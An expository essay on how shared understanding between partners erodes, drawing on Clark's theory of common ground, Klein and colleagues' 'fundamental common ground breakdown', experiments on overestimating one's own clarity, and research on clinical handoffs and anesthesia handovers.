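# How common ground decays and breaks down across handoffs, interruptions and long tasks

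## What common ground is and how partners keep it current

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners in a shared task take each other to hold. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker brought the term into the study of conversation in 1978. The psychologist Herbert Clark later built a general account of cooperation on it, and teamwork researchers have applied that account to surgery, aviation and other joint work. Because of common ground, partners don't have to explain everything. But it becomes outdated as events move on, when one person takes over from another, and when interruptions distract them. Often neither partner notices.

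*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004; published as a book chapter in 2005) begins with two anesthesiologists at an operation to clip an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery of the brain. During a quiet period before the surgeons had exposed the aneurysm, the attending, the senior of the two, left to check on another case. While he was away, the patient's heart rate dropped. The resident, a doctor still in training, noticed the drop, treated it and paged him. The treatment overshot, and the heart was beating too fast by the time the attending returned. He looked at the monitors as he came in and said, "Nice and tachycardic", meaning that the rate was high. The resident replied that this was better than "nice and bradycardic", meaning too low.

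The attending could gather from that reply that the fast rate had followed a slow one, and that the slow one needed explaining. The resident could leave out the paragraph of explanation an outsider would have needed, because both doctors knew the two terms and knew that a slow heart is worse than a fast one in this operation. The resident also knew what the attending had missed.

### What the term covers

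Clark defines common ground as the sum of people's mutual knowledge, beliefs and suppositions, and most of the difficulty lies in the word "mutual". His own example, in the chapter *Common ground* of Clark's *Using Language* (1996), is a father and son on a beach with a conch shell between them. That the shell is there is common ground, because both can see the scene and the scene itself makes plain that both can see it. In general, a proposition p is common ground in a group if there is some basis b for it, such that:

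1. everyone in the group has information that b holds;
2. b shows each of them that the others have this information too;
3. b shows each of them that p.

The shared basis for common ground is finite, and people can usually point to it: an agreement they made, a scene they are both looking at, or a convention of their trade. Many theorists had described mutual knowledge as an endless series: I know that p, you know that I know it, I know that you know that I know it, and so on. Clark rejects the series as a description of anything in people's heads. By its fourth step, two people would have to keep track of 16 propositions, and three people of 81.

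Two people can hold the same belief and still lack a proper basis for it. Clark imagines that he and his son each believe they have an understanding that he will be home at six. He believes it because of a note he left, which his son never read. His son believes it because of a different note, which never reached Clark. Their beliefs match by luck, and neither is justified. Neither of them can check this himself, because only an all-knowing observer could state what two people have in common, and each person acts on a private belief about it. If the father takes a shell for a snail shell and the son takes the same shell for a conch, both will think they agree until the father mentions "the snail shell" and the son asks which one he means.

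Klein and colleagues apply Clark's three-part division of common ground to people at work. The first part is what the partners bring with them: general knowledge, the conventions of their profession and of their hospital or firm, and what each knows about the other's training and habits. The second is the events they have been through together, including the options those events have closed off (a surgeon cannot undo a cut) and the precedents they have set, such as who takes the lead. The third is the current state of the work, which is often visible, like the position of the pieces on a chessboard.

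Some of these parts are easier to establish than others. People get much of their initial common ground at once by belonging to the same community. When Clark learns that a new acquaintance is an ophthalmologist, he assumes that she knows the anatomy and diseases of the eye, and a fellow ophthalmologist could treat all of that knowledge as common ground from the first minute. Community membership doesn't provide shared history, so a surgeon who joins an operation halfway has the same training as the others but needs somebody to explain what happened in the last hour. Klein and colleagues warn that people looking at the same current scene can wrongly believe that they see it the same way.

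### Grounding, and how much of it is enough

Partners add to their common ground by grounding, which means exchanging evidence to establish that something has been understood. *Grounding in Communication*, by Clark and Brennan (1991), describes a recorded conversation in which a man they call Alan asks a woman they call Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says yeah, and she then answers no. On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan had only presented his question when he finished saying it. To have asked it, he also needed Barbara to accept it by giving evidence that she understood, which took two more turns and the start of her answer.

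At the end of such a presentation, the listener may not have noticed that anyone spoke, may have noticed without hearing the words correctly, may have heard the words without understanding what the speaker meant, or may have understood. Clark and Brennan argue that people ordinarily look for positive evidence of understanding, whereas many theories of language suppose that speakers assume they have been understood until the listener says something like "what?". A nod or an "uh huh" is one kind of positive evidence. A fitting next turn is better, since an answer that suits the question shows how the listener understood it. The most basic kind is continued attention, which a speaker can see for as long as the listener keeps looking. When the details matter, people do more. In one of the recorded exchanges, a speaker reads out part of a book's identification number, "F six two", and the listener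 repeats it before they go on.

Understanding is never perfect, and every confirmation could itself need confirming, so partners need a point at which to stop. Clark and Brennan call this point the grounding criterion, which partners meet when they mutually believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. Partners try to reach it with the least joint effort, so a speaker will often offer a rough phrase and let the listener help repair it. Klein and colleagues contrast friends chatting, who settle for nods, with two parties drawing up a contract, who test each other's reading of the terms.

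*Dissecting Common Ground* (Koschmann, Goodwin and colleagues, 2001) describes an operation, recorded at a teaching hospital, that had two such purposes at once. A surgical resident was removing a gallbladder through small openings, guided by a camera inside the patient, while an attending surgeon who had done the procedure at least 1,200 times supervised. A medical student at his first operation held the camera. The surgeons had to find and clip the cystic artery, which supplies the gallbladder; clipping the wrong structure can cause serious complications. The resident pointed out the artery to the student on the screen, and it took six attempts before the student tentatively indicated that he saw it.

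Nobody could tell whether he did, because his word was the only evidence, but that was enough for a first lesson. The pointing had also shown the attending which artery the resident thought it was, and the attending was less sure. He said "That may be right", which the resident heard as the beginning of "right hepatic", the name of a different artery. The two surgeons agreed to keep looking. Before this exchange, each could have assumed they agreed about what was on the screen. The attending's doubt emerged only because the resident was explaining things to a beginner.

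### Koschmann's objection

Koschmann came to think that the concept itself was flawed. The 2001 paper still describes Clark's vocabulary as useful, but it identifies a gap in his early model, developed with Catherine Marshall. In that model, a speaker can refer to something in view on the assumption that the listener can locate it. The student could see the screen clearly but lacked a surgeon's ability to see an artery in a white stripe of tissue. If "can locate it" includes that ability, the assumption is about as hard to explain as mutual understanding was to begin with.

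Two years later, in *Reconsidering Common Ground*, Koschmann and LeBaron (2003) again drew on a recorded operation. They called common ground "a confusing metaphor rather than a useful explanatory mechanism" and urged researchers to describe joint activity without it, partly because they could not find it, directly or indirectly, in the talk they studied. In *The Trouble with Common Ground*, Koschmann (2016) added that Clark's model does not adequately explain how meaning emerges for each person from one turn to the next. He suggested starting instead from the social theorist Alfred Schütz's work on how people coordinate their motives.

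Nova, Sangin and Dillenbourg give the fullest reply in *Reconsidering Clark's Theory in CSCW* (computer-supported cooperative work). They argue that common ground refers to a process of building and maintaining understanding, and that the critics mistake it for a store of identical contents in two minds. Much of what partners use in this process is observable, such as explicit agreements and visible features of the setting. To show this, they had ten groups of three students hunt for a virtual object across a campus with tablet computers, then replayed each game to the players and asked how they had known what their partners were doing. The players most often cited the plan they had made beforehand, followed by the messages they had written on a shared map.

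Klein and colleagues also call common ground a process and say that partners need not know or think the same things. (Feltovich co-wrote both that chapter and the 2001 surgery paper, so the two sides' views are fairly close.) The reply departs from Clark's definition, in which common ground is a body of beliefs and "grounding" is the process. It seems better to keep the two separate. A camera can record grounding, but researchers have to infer the beliefs. The hunters' recollections are evidence of what they remembered relying on, which is weaker than evidence of what they mutually believed. Koschmann is right about that much, and someone whose job is to analyse transcripts may do well to drop the term. It is harder to drop when explaining why a team failed, because the failure is often one partner's false belief about what another knew.

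### The joint action ladder

According to Clark's joint action ladder, as Klein and colleagues present it, a message succeeds only if the recipient attends to it, perceives what it contains, understands it and acts on it. The first three rungs match the states that Clark and Brennan describe for a listener. A message can fail at any rung. An e-mail may never come to the recipient's attention because his system is down. He may open it to see what it is about but skip the details, read every word but misunderstand it, or understand it but do nothing.

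Evidence that a message reached one rung of the ladder is normally evidence that it reached the lower rungs too. If a colleague answers a request for a phone call with "I'm free all tomorrow afternoon", the sender can conclude without asking that he noticed, read and understood the request, because people normally have to do all three before they can act on a message. Reaching a lower rung doesn't guarantee reaching a higher one. A message can be sent and never arrive, or arrive and go unread, and someone who replies "got it" may have misread it. Klein and colleagues consider it very risky to infer a higher rung from a lower one, and they trace the most typical breakdown between partners to this kind of inference, when one partner takes the other's silence as a sign of understanding.

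Downward evidence also has a limit, because an action shows understanding only if a misunderstanding would have led to a different action. If a sender leaves a nurse a note to give the usual dose and she gives it, she may never have seen the note. The sender can learn from her action whether she understood the note only if it specifies an unusual dose.

### Keeping common ground current

Klein and colleagues apply all this to joint activity, meaning work in which what each party does depends on what the other does, and both intend to work together. Two pianists playing the same piece in separate rooms are not engaged in it. People who are have usually entered into a tacit agreement, part of which is to watch for lost common ground and repair it. The chapter describes six things that teams do to that end:

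1. They prepare, by agreeing on the content of the task and on routines before the work starts.
2. They sustain common ground during the work with reminders and clarifications, which also give others a chance to challenge an assumption.
3. They update partners on changes that happened out of their sight or while they were busy.
4. They monitor one another for signs that common ground is breaking down.
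5. They detect anomalies, events that do not fit and so suggest that it has already gone.
6. They repair it.

Several of these appear in the anesthesiologists' brief exchange. The resident's page began an update. The attending's remark showed how he read the monitors, which let the resident see that the reading was incomplete and correct it in reply. In a relay race, another of the chapter's cases, the waiting runner watches how tired the incoming runner looks and may start more slowly to take the baton early.

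The list is a classification drawn from cases, and it doesn't show how much each activity contributes. Klein and others are more definite that common ground erodes all the time, as it did in the incidents they had studied earlier. They therefore regard detecting and repairing the erosion as a normal part of teamwork, and they don't think writing down every assumption could prevent it. Every check also takes time and attention, and partners who try to save effort will stop checking once things seem clear enough.

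What partners need to repair depends on how they lost common ground. Sometimes they never shared the assumption, as with the snail shell and the conch. They had too little evidence from the start that they meant the same thing, and a better exchange then might have exposed the difference.

In other cases they did share it, but one of them has since forgotten. In Clark and Marshall's model, a speaker may refer to something out of view by assuming that the listener, who attended to it earlier, can recall it. A reminder fixes the problem if the listener can't, but the speaker has little reason to offer one, because the listener's original acknowledgment was genuine. Something similar happens to an AI agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps by calling software tools. The model can use only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. Once an early instruction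 drops out of that window, it no longer guides the agent unless something puts it back.

An assumption that both partners share can also become false while both still remember it. The attending anesthesiologist had left a stable patient. He remembered the case accurately, and what the resident had told him was correct. A reminder would only have repeated what was no longer true. He needed to learn what had changed since he left, and only someone who had stayed in the room could tell him that the heart had first slowed.

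## How partners diverge without noticing

The attending anesthesiologist knew that he had missed something, because the resident had paged him and the monitors showed a changed patient. Partners are worse off when neither of them has any such sign. Klein and colleagues met one version of this so often in the incidents they examined that they gave it a name, the fundamental common ground breakdown. It has four steps:

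1. A believes that B knows something.
2. B doesn't know it, and doesn't know that he should.
3. B therefore doesn't ask.
4. A takes the lack of a question as confirmation that B knows.

Their first example is a conference talk. Gary had spoken on decision making in Scotland, and someone in the audience asked him to give the same presentation in Vienna a few months later. He couldn't go, so his colleague Dave agreed to take his place. Dave had no time to prepare, but Gary assured him that he could reuse the Scottish presentation, and asked Veronica, his production associate, to give it to Dave. Gary meant everything he had used in Scotland, including the handouts for an exercise, which were in a separate text file. Veronica thought "presentation" meant the slide file, so she sent Dave only that.

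The day before Dave's flight, Gary stopped by and found him under pressure because he still had materials to pull together. This puzzled Gary, who thought there was nothing left to prepare. Dave confirmed that Veronica had sent him the presentation. They went through it slide by slide until Gary asked where the exercise materials were, and Dave said he knew nothing about them.

Gary wrongly assumed that Dave had the whole set. Veronica had done what she thought Gary wanted, and Dave's answers were true. If Veronica had told Gary exactly which file she was sending, he might have noticed the omission, but Klein and colleagues doubt that she would have given that much detail unless she was already unsure. They think Gary could best have avoided the problem by telling her that he wanted Dave to run the same program in Vienna.

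### Why silence misleads

Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief, shows what goes wrong at the fourth step. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose A is 90 percent sure that B knows something, and suppose that a B who knows it never asks. After B stays silent, A's confidence should be:

P(B knows, given silence) = P(B knows) ÷ [P(B knows) + P(B doesn't know) × P(silence, if B doesn't know)]

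If A thinks that an ignorant B would ask 80 percent of the time, the chance of silence from an ignorant B is 20 percent. After B stays silent, A's confidence that B is informed rises to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20), or about 98 percent. If an ignorant B would really ask only 5 percent of the time, it should rise to only 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.95), or about 90.5 percent. A has therefore raised the estimate by nearly eight percentage points when B's silence justified half a point. A now puts the risk that B is uninformed at about 2 percent when it is still almost 10.

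The 80 percent estimate is reasonable for the person A is picturing, someone who knows that a talk comes with an exercise and will very probably ask for it if it's missing. But Dave had never heard of the exercise, so he started filling the gap himself.

Repeated silence makes A more overconfident. If B passes up three chances to ask, and A treats each as independent evidence, A's confidence rises above 99.9 percent. With the true 5 percent rate, it would reach only about 91 percent. Even that is too high, because a person who doesn't know to ask on Monday probably won't know on Tuesday either.

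### The cascade and the surprise

A interprets what B says and does next on the assumption that B has the missing knowledge, so some of B's behavior looks odd. According to Klein and colleagues, A explains these oddities away with more and more elaborate accounts, which add to the distortion, and the partners' understandings of the situation move further apart.

With the same invented numbers, A need not be especially stubborn to do this. Suppose that B, after one silence, does something that an uninformed person is ten times as likely to do as an informed one. If A had read the silence correctly, his confidence that B knows would now drop to about 49 percent, and he would probably check. Because he misread it, he is still about 82 percent sure, and he looks for another explanation, such as that B is tired or has a different plan. If he settles on one, he has a second false belief about B,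 which he will use to interpret the next oddity.

This usually ends in a coordination surprise, an event that makes no sense to one partner and so reveals that the two understand the situation differently. Dave's workload was such an event for Gary, and it came in time. Klein and colleagues say that partners too often discover the difference only after an accident or a failure. They add that people usually react first by thinking of the other person, "Is he stupid, or crazy?", which makes it harder to find out what he didn't know.

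They distinguish a fundamental breakdown from a simple lack of shared understanding. A surgeon who joins an operation halfway also lacks information, but everyone can see that she has just arrived, so somebody fills her in. A fundamental breakdown happens only when someone has a false belief about what their partner knows and therefore sees no reason to explain anything.

### Two flights

In a simulator study of how airline pilots make decisions, a crew faced a fuel leak in one wing. Such leaks are rare, and the crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain reasoned that a real leak would make that wing lighter and change how the plane handled, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said no. It took the crew another ten minutes to work out that they were losing fuel.

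When the crew watched the video at the debriefing, the captain and flight engineer thought they had found the culprit. The first officer asked to see the tape again. He said the plane had in fact been handling badly. He had been so busy keeping it level that he had lost track of the discussion, and he had assumed the other two knew about the leak. He didn't consider himself to be having trouble, because he could keep the plane level.

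The captain wrongly assumed that the first officer knew what the question was for, and the first officer wrongly assumed that the captain had already accepted the leak. If the captain had asked whether the plane was out of balance, the answer would have exposed both assumptions. The case differs slightly from the four-step script because the captain did ask and got an honest reply, but his question was so vague that the reply misled him much as silence would have.

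The other flight was a real one, from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami. After it left, the airline's dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms ahead and, with the captain's agreement, issued a new route, which air traffic control approved. The dispatcher then turned his attention to the roughly 30 other planes he was responsible for. A second control center, which was taking over the flight, then rejected the new route and put the plane back on its original one, and the captain accepted the change. The old route trapped the plane south of the storms, where it circled waiting for a gap until fuel began to run low. The crew finally flew through the weather to reach Miami, the only usable airfield in the area.

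The captain wrongly believed that the second center knew about the storms and had complete, detailed weather information, so an instruction to go back to the old route could look like a considered decision. The center was concentrating on north-south traffic along Florida's east coast and lacked full data on the weather in the plane's path. The captain could have exposed the mismatch by mentioning the storms when he accepted the change, and the center could have done so by asking why the plane had a new route. The dispatcher could have explained the reason for the new route to both, but he didn't know that anyone was reconsidering it.

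Klein and colleagues also count it as a form of this breakdown when a partner drops out of the joint activity without saying so. They borrow an example in which Bob, who doesn't know the way home from a party, follows Alice's car. If Bob takes a wrong turn, Alice may conclude that he now knows the way and stop looking out for him, while he still thinks she is leading him home.

### Six reasons why teams lose common ground

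From their earlier incident studies, Klein and colleagues list six typical reasons:

1. The team members lack experience in working together.
2. They have access to different data.
3. The leader has given them directives without a clear rationale.
4. They don't know about differences in one another's situation, such as a heavier workload or competing priorities.
5. They lose communications unexpectedly, or lack the skill to repair the loss.
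6. They fail to monitor whether messages have been confirmed, and become confused about who knows what.

The sixth reason is the fundamental breakdown itself, and several of the others make it more likely. On the Miami flight, the captain and the second center had different data and priorities. In the simulator, the captain didn't realize how hard the first officer was working. Veronica had an instruction without its rationale. The list doesn't rank the reasons or show how often each occurred, and a single incident can involve three or four of them.

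### How badly people judge whether others have understood them

All three cases begin with someone who overestimates what a partner has grasped, and psychologists can produce that error in the laboratory. *Illusion of Transparency*, an essay on this research, describes a demonstration by Keysar and Bly (1995) that used the obsolete idiom "the goose hangs high". They told one group that it meant the future looks good and another that it meant the future looks gloomy. Each group thought an uninformed listener would give the idiom the meaning that group had just learned.

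Keysar and Henly's *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002) tested people who were trying to make themselves clear. According to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, 40 pairs of native English speakers, mostly undergraduates, worked through 16 ambiguous sentences, such as "Angela killed the man with the gun", where either person might have the gun. The speaker had to convey an assigned meaning by voice, and the listener had to identify it. After each sentence, the speaker turned away so as not to see the listener's face and estimated whether the listener had understood.

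Speakers knew in advance that the sentences were ambiguous, but they still believed that listeners had understood them 72 percent of the time, when the true figure was 61 percent. Most of their errors were overestimates. They thought they had been understood in 46 percent of the cases where listeners had misunderstood, and thought they had not been understood in only 12 percent of the cases where listeners had understood. (The Chicago Maroon and Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, both wrongly give 46 percent as the share of errors among the times when speakers felt understood. The other figures put that share at about a quarter.) Listeners were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so they didn't help speakers notice the errors.

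Kruger and colleagues' *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005) extended the finding to writing, which carries no tone of voice. In five experiments, people tended to overestimate how well they could convey emotion and tone by e-mail. The proposed explanation is that a writer who means a line sarcastically "hears" the sarcasm while writing it and struggles to imagine reading the line without it. The last two experiments gave this explanation some support.

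*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022) repeated the work in Mandarin in a larger, preregistered experiment, with 120 pairs of native speakers sitting back to back. Each speaker said 12 ambiguous phrases, such as "What have you been up to?", trying to convey one of four listed meanings, which ranged from a suspicion of infidelity to an ordinary greeting. Listeners chose the right meaning 44 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from random guessing. Speakers estimated that listeners had been right 70 percent of the time, and listeners estimated 85 percent.

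The researchers also counted how often the two errors coincided, which is relevant to the fourth step of the script. In 61 percent of rounds, speaker and listener both believed they had succeeded, and in 48 percent of those rounds they were wrong. So in nearly three out of ten rounds overall, the listener would have had no reason to ask and the speaker no reason to check. People's confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right.

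The researchers then played the recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese. These listeners picked the right meaning 35 percent of the time, presumably with help from intonation, but believed they had done so 65 percent of the time. The speakers knew that these listeners didn't understand Chinese, but still expected them to be right half the time.

The overestimation looks solid, but its cause is less clear. The common explanation is egocentrism, in which people who know the intended meaning can't set that knowledge aside. But Keysar and Henly also told 37 people what each speaker meant before playing them recordings of the speakers. These overhearers knew as much as the speakers did, yet they put the success rate at 56 percent, slightly below the actual rate. Keysar suggested that the effort of speaking interferes with judging, and that speakers give too much credit to the pauses and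 stresses they know they put in. Neither suggestion can explain why listeners also overestimated in the Mandarin experiment and in Kruger and colleagues' work, since listeners don't know the intended meaning and haven't tried to convey it. The overestimation probably has more than one cause.

Familiarity doesn't seem to prevent this problem, which complicates the first of the six reasons. *Couples sometimes communicate no better than strangers, study finds* (UChicago News) describes an experiment in which speakers were more confident that their spouses had understood them than that strangers had, but communicated no better with their spouses. A similar experiment with 60 students and their friends had the same result. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026) found a comparable effect between languages. Italians overestimated their understanding more when they listened to Spanish than to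 a distant Chinese dialect, because the closer language made them more confident. A team that has worked together for years has more common ground than a new one, but its members may still rely on it too much.

None of these experiments let the listener reply, so *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* applies its results directly only to one-way communication such as e-mails, notes and voicemails. In conversation people can repair misunderstandings, though the repair can also go wrong. The paper gives the example of Y. Bassok, who was booking a ticket by telephone. When the travel agent asked for his first initial and last name, he began with "Y". She heard "why?" and explained that she needed it for the reservation. He saw the mistake, told her that Y was his initial, and spelled out his surname. She said OK and sent him a ticket for Y. Bass, apparently having taken the last two letters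 as a question.

### Are such breakdowns inevitable?

Klein and colleagues assert that breakdowns in common ground are inevitable however careful people are, and that "no amount of procedure or documentation can totally prevent them". They argue that partners lose common ground in some respects even while building it in others, because each has access to different information and interprets it differently. Their evidence is the erosion of common ground they saw in their earlier incident studies.

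We can't tell from incidents how often this happens. Researchers study an incident because something in it went wrong or nearly did, so a collection of them will be full of breakdowns whether these occur in one exchange out of ten or one out of ten thousand. The dispatcher on the Miami flight was handling about 30 other planes that day, and we can't tell from the case whether their crews and controllers understood one another. Breakdowns can also go uncounted because they cause no visible trouble. If Dave had quietly written a good exercise of his own and flown to Vienna, nobody might have noticed the breakdown.

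The experiments do give a misunderstanding rate, but a figure of 39 or 56 percent can't stand in for the rate in an operating room. The phrases were ambiguous by design, and the participants had no way to clear them up. On the other hand, the participants knew that every phrase could mean several things, a warning that people at work seldom get. The tendency to think that the message got through when it didn't carries over better than the rates do.

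Read literally, the claim that procedures can't "totally prevent" breakdowns is hard to dispute but not very informative. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one message in a thousand leads to a breakdown, independently of the others. A team that exchanges a thousand messages then has a 63 percent chance of at least one breakdown, and the chance approaches certainty as messages accumulate. A procedure that cut the rate to one in ten thousand would still not prevent every breakdown, but it would lower the chance over the same thousand messages to about 10 percent. Klein and colleagues give good reason to keep watching for lost common ground even where procedures are sound, but their incidents are no reason to think that procedures make little difference. Measuring that difference requires counting the exchanges that went well along with those that didn't.

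## What is lost when responsibility changes hands

Hospital handoffs are good for that counting because staff hold them at set times every day, whether or not anything goes wrong. A handoff, or handover, transfers both information and responsibility for unfinished work from one party to another. The two aren't always transferred together, and either can be lost.

### One patient at a shift change

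Mrs. Lind, an invented patient, is 71 and has a kidney infection and a weak heart. At two in the afternoon her blood pressure fell. The day doctor gave her fluid through a drip, the usual first response, but her heart couldn't cope with the extra volume and she became short of breath. She was comfortable again by four. The day doctor has decided that if the pressure falls again, nobody should give her more fluid, and intensive care should raise the pressure with drugs instead. The day doctor is also waiting for a blood culture, a test that identifies bacteria in the blood and the antibiotics that kill them. The result should arrive at about ten, but the day doctor goes home at seven.

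By then she knows more about Mrs. Lind than anyone could learn from the chart. It contains the two o'clock blood pressure and the fluid order, with exact times, but not her reason for avoiding more fluid or her plan. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human–AI Task Handover*, describe this split as a general one. System records are precise but cover only what somebody has set them up to capture, whereas a worker's own account includes intentions and strategy but is prone to omissions and slips of memory. For 13 unfinished laboratory tasks, they estimated that a report combining both sources would save a successor more searching than either source alone. (Nobody actually resumed the tasks from the reports.)

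The day doctor then has to choose what to pass on, and she has little time. Intensive-care physicians in *Handover patterns* spent an average of just under three minutes on each patient, with nine or ten patients to a session. She also works partly from memory. Bishop and colleagues cite research in which junior doctors were more likely to rely on memory alone for facts that took longer to look up, and made more errors as a result. The day doctor remembers the breathlessness but leaves it out because she thinks it has passed.

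On the handoff sheet she types "kidney infection, weak heart, IV antibiotics, cultures pending". Aloud, she adds that Mrs. Lind has been fine since the afternoon and that someone should chase the cultures. She never states the plan about fluid because, to her, "weak heart" implies it. Such omissions are common. *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents* reports that chief residents watched 38 handoffs on pediatric wards and found lapses in half of them. The most common lapse was a missing contingency plan, in 12 handoffs, although the residents were using a format with a place for one. In *Patient handoffs and multi-specialty trainee perspectives across an institution*, a survey of 687 doctors in training at Stanford, about a third of the time handoffs didn't consistently mention code status (whether staff should try to resuscitate a patient whose heart stops), even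 for patients who had limits on resuscitation.

The night doctor hears "fine" and writes down "cultures". He doesn't ask what to do if the blood pressure falls, because nothing he has heard suggests it might. The day doctor takes his silence to mean the night doctor has the full picture, which completes a fundamental common ground breakdown.

Responsibility can be lost separately from information. For example, a night doctor may assume that the laboratory will phone him with any worrying result, when it actually phones the doctor who ordered the test, who has gone home. Arora, in *Informational Packet on Handoff Work*, reports something similar from nine residency programs at the University of Chicago, where doctors sometimes transferred information and responsibility at different times and places. Some of the causes were mundane, such as a printer without paper, which could keep a resident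 from updating the written handoff. All the chief residents said that a spoken handoff was compulsory, but acknowledged that it didn't always happen because people were in clinic or in the operating room.

At two in the morning Mrs. Lind's blood pressure falls. The night doctor gives fluid, as most doctors would, and she becomes breathless again. Her culture result, which has been in the system since ten, shows that her antibiotic doesn't work on these bacteria. He knows that a culture exists, so he can look up the result. But there was also a plan that nobody wrote down, and he can't look for it because he has no reason to suspect that there was one.

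### What interns thought they had passed on

In *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010) measured how well doctors notice such losses. At a children's hospital in Chicago, the intern (a first-year resident) coming off a long shift handed over to a colleague at 11:30 each morning. Immediately afterward, researchers asked the outgoing intern to predict what the colleague would list as the most important information about each patient, and why it mattered. At 1:00 p.m., they asked the colleague for the actual list. Both interns could consult the written handoff while answering. The analysis covered 19 pairs of interviews and 72 patients.

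Outgoing interns expected their colleagues to mention an average of 2.6 items per patient, but the colleagues mentioned 1.6. For 40 percent of patients, the colleague didn't mention the item that the outgoing intern expected them to rank first, and for another 20 percent the colleague mentioned it but ranked it lower. The paper's abstract describes all 60 percent as information "not successfully communicated", which is too strong for the items that were only ranked lower. When the outgoing intern had given a reason for something, the colleague failed to report that reason 60 percent of the time. Sometimes the two gave different reasons. For example, one outgoing intern wanted a colleague to follow up with a case manager to make sure she had talked to the patient's regular doctor, but the colleague thought the purpose was to check that nothing was delaying the patient's discharge.

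Colleagues reported 65 percent of the to-do items and 69 percent of the "if this, then that" items, but only 38 percent of the items that were just things to know. So if the day doctor had told her colleague about the fluid plan, he would probably have taken it up. Contingency plans seem to fail mainly earlier, when the outgoing person doesn't think to state them.

Neither side felt that anything was wrong. The incoming interns rated how well the handoff had prepared them at 8.8 out of 10, higher than the 8.0 that the outgoing interns had guessed. The handoffs also took place in good conditions, with a dedicated room, a written sheet and senior residents listening. Interns did no better late in the year than early on, so practice alone didn't fix the problem.

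The 40 percent figure doesn't measure how much the interns knew, though, because an intern asked for the most important items may know another one and consider it minor. Chang and colleagues also compared two interviews, so they couldn't tell whether the outgoing intern had never mentioned an item or the colleague had failed to take it in. Simulations avoid that problem because the researchers know what there was to pass on. In *Measured and perceived handover effectiveness among nurse, paramedic and medical students*, medical students passed on 61 percent of the data items in one set of simulated handovers.

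### Speech, notes and printed sheets

Two British experiments tested how well information survives repeated handovers. Pothier and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot study to show the loss of important data in nursing handover*, had nurses pass on details of 12 fictional patients through five consecutive handovers. When the nurses only spoke, they lost all the data after three handovers. When they took notes, 31 percent was still correct after five. When a typed sheet accompanied the spoken handover, they lost very little. Bhabra and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental comparison of handover methods*, ran a similar test with doctors. Speech alone preserved 2.5 percent of the information, speech with notes 85.5 percent, and a printed sheet 99 percent.

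Small losses add up quickly over several handovers. If the nurses lost the same share of information at each of their five note-taking handovers, they kept about 79 percent each time, which left roughly 31 percent after the fifth. A nurse who took in that much of a briefing might reasonably think it had gone well.

The ranking of the three methods is believable, but the percentages won't carry over to a ward, where staff can recover a fact lost in conversation by looking at the patient, reading the chart or asking the nurse who was there yesterday. The two experiments' figures for notes also differ widely, 31 percent against 85.5, which suggests that the result depends heavily on who takes the notes and how.

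The printed sheet did so well partly because the researchers had put everything on it. Mrs. Lind's sheet left out the fluid plan, so the plan would still be missing after five handovers even if every word on the sheet were preserved. Chang's interns also had a written handoff, yet they disagreed about which item mattered most. A written handoff can preserve facts, but the next reader must still work out which of them matter that night.

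### Counting communication failures

It is harder to establish whether these losses injure patients. One approach is to study malpractice claims, as Humphrey, Sundberg and colleagues (2022) did in *Frequency and Nature of Communication and Handoff Failures in Medical Malpractice Claims*, using a random sample from 2001 to 2011. According to ECRI's *To reduce malpractice claims improve communication*, they found communication failures in 49 percent of the claims, and 40 percent of those failures involved a failed handoff, or roughly a fifth of all claims. The reviewers judged that a handoff tool could possibly have averted 77 percent of the failed handoffs. The information most notably left out, as CRICO's *Structured Patient Handoff* explains, was how ill the patient was and what to do if things changed, a pattern that Mrs. Lind's case fits.

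Like Klein and colleagues' incidents, these figures have no comparison group. The 38 handoffs that the chief residents watched were not selected because a patient had been harmed, yet half had a lapse and nearly a third lacked a contingency plan. To show that lapses harm patients, researchers would have to find lapses more often among harmed patients than among similar unharmed patients, judging both groups by the same standard.

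The claims are also a selected group. CRICO, which supplied the database, notes that claims with communication errors were less likely to end in denial, dismissal or withdrawal. If lawyers know this, they will prefer such cases, and the database will overrepresent them. Reviewers also know how each case turned out, which makes an omission look more important than it did at the time.

*Communication failures contributing to patient injury in anaesthesia malpractice claims* (2021) defines a communication failure as any communication that was incomplete, inaccurate, absent or late, which is broad enough to include most busy conversations. Chang and colleagues cite estimates that communication failures contribute to anywhere from 15 to 67 percent of adverse events. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* presents it as established that ineffective handoffs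 are responsible for 80 percent of serious medical errors. An injury usually has several causes, so the share of cases that involve a communication failure can be far larger than the share that better communication would have prevented. A hospital therefore cannot use any of these figures to work out how many injuries it would avoid by improving its handoffs.

### Handing over in the middle of an operation

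Anesthesia offers a better test because the anesthesiologist changes partway through some operations but not others. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesia Care and Adverse Postoperative Outcomes Among Patients* (Jones, Cherry and colleagues, 2018) compared operations with and without a complete handover among 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario. Complete handovers occurred in 1.9 percent of the operations. After statistical adjustment, patients in that group were 45 percent more likely to die and 25 percent more likely to have a major complication within 30 days.

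Such a comparison can be confounded by anything that makes both a handover and a bad outcome more likely, as longer surgery may well do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of patients have complications after short operations and 30 percent after long ones, whether or not there is a handover, and that handovers happen in 10 percent of short operations and 50 percent of long ones. With a thousand operations of each kind, 27 percent of patients with a handover will have complications, compared with 17 percent of those without, only because most handovers happen in long operations.

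Researchers can remove this distortion by comparing operations of similar length, and Jones and colleagues adjusted for duration, along with age, illnesses and type of surgery. They could adjust only for what the records contained. If a patient bleeds unexpectedly, the operation may run past the end of a shift, so that the complication causes the handover. This is a particular worry in Ontario, where fewer than one operation in fifty had a handover and something unusual may have prompted many of those handovers.

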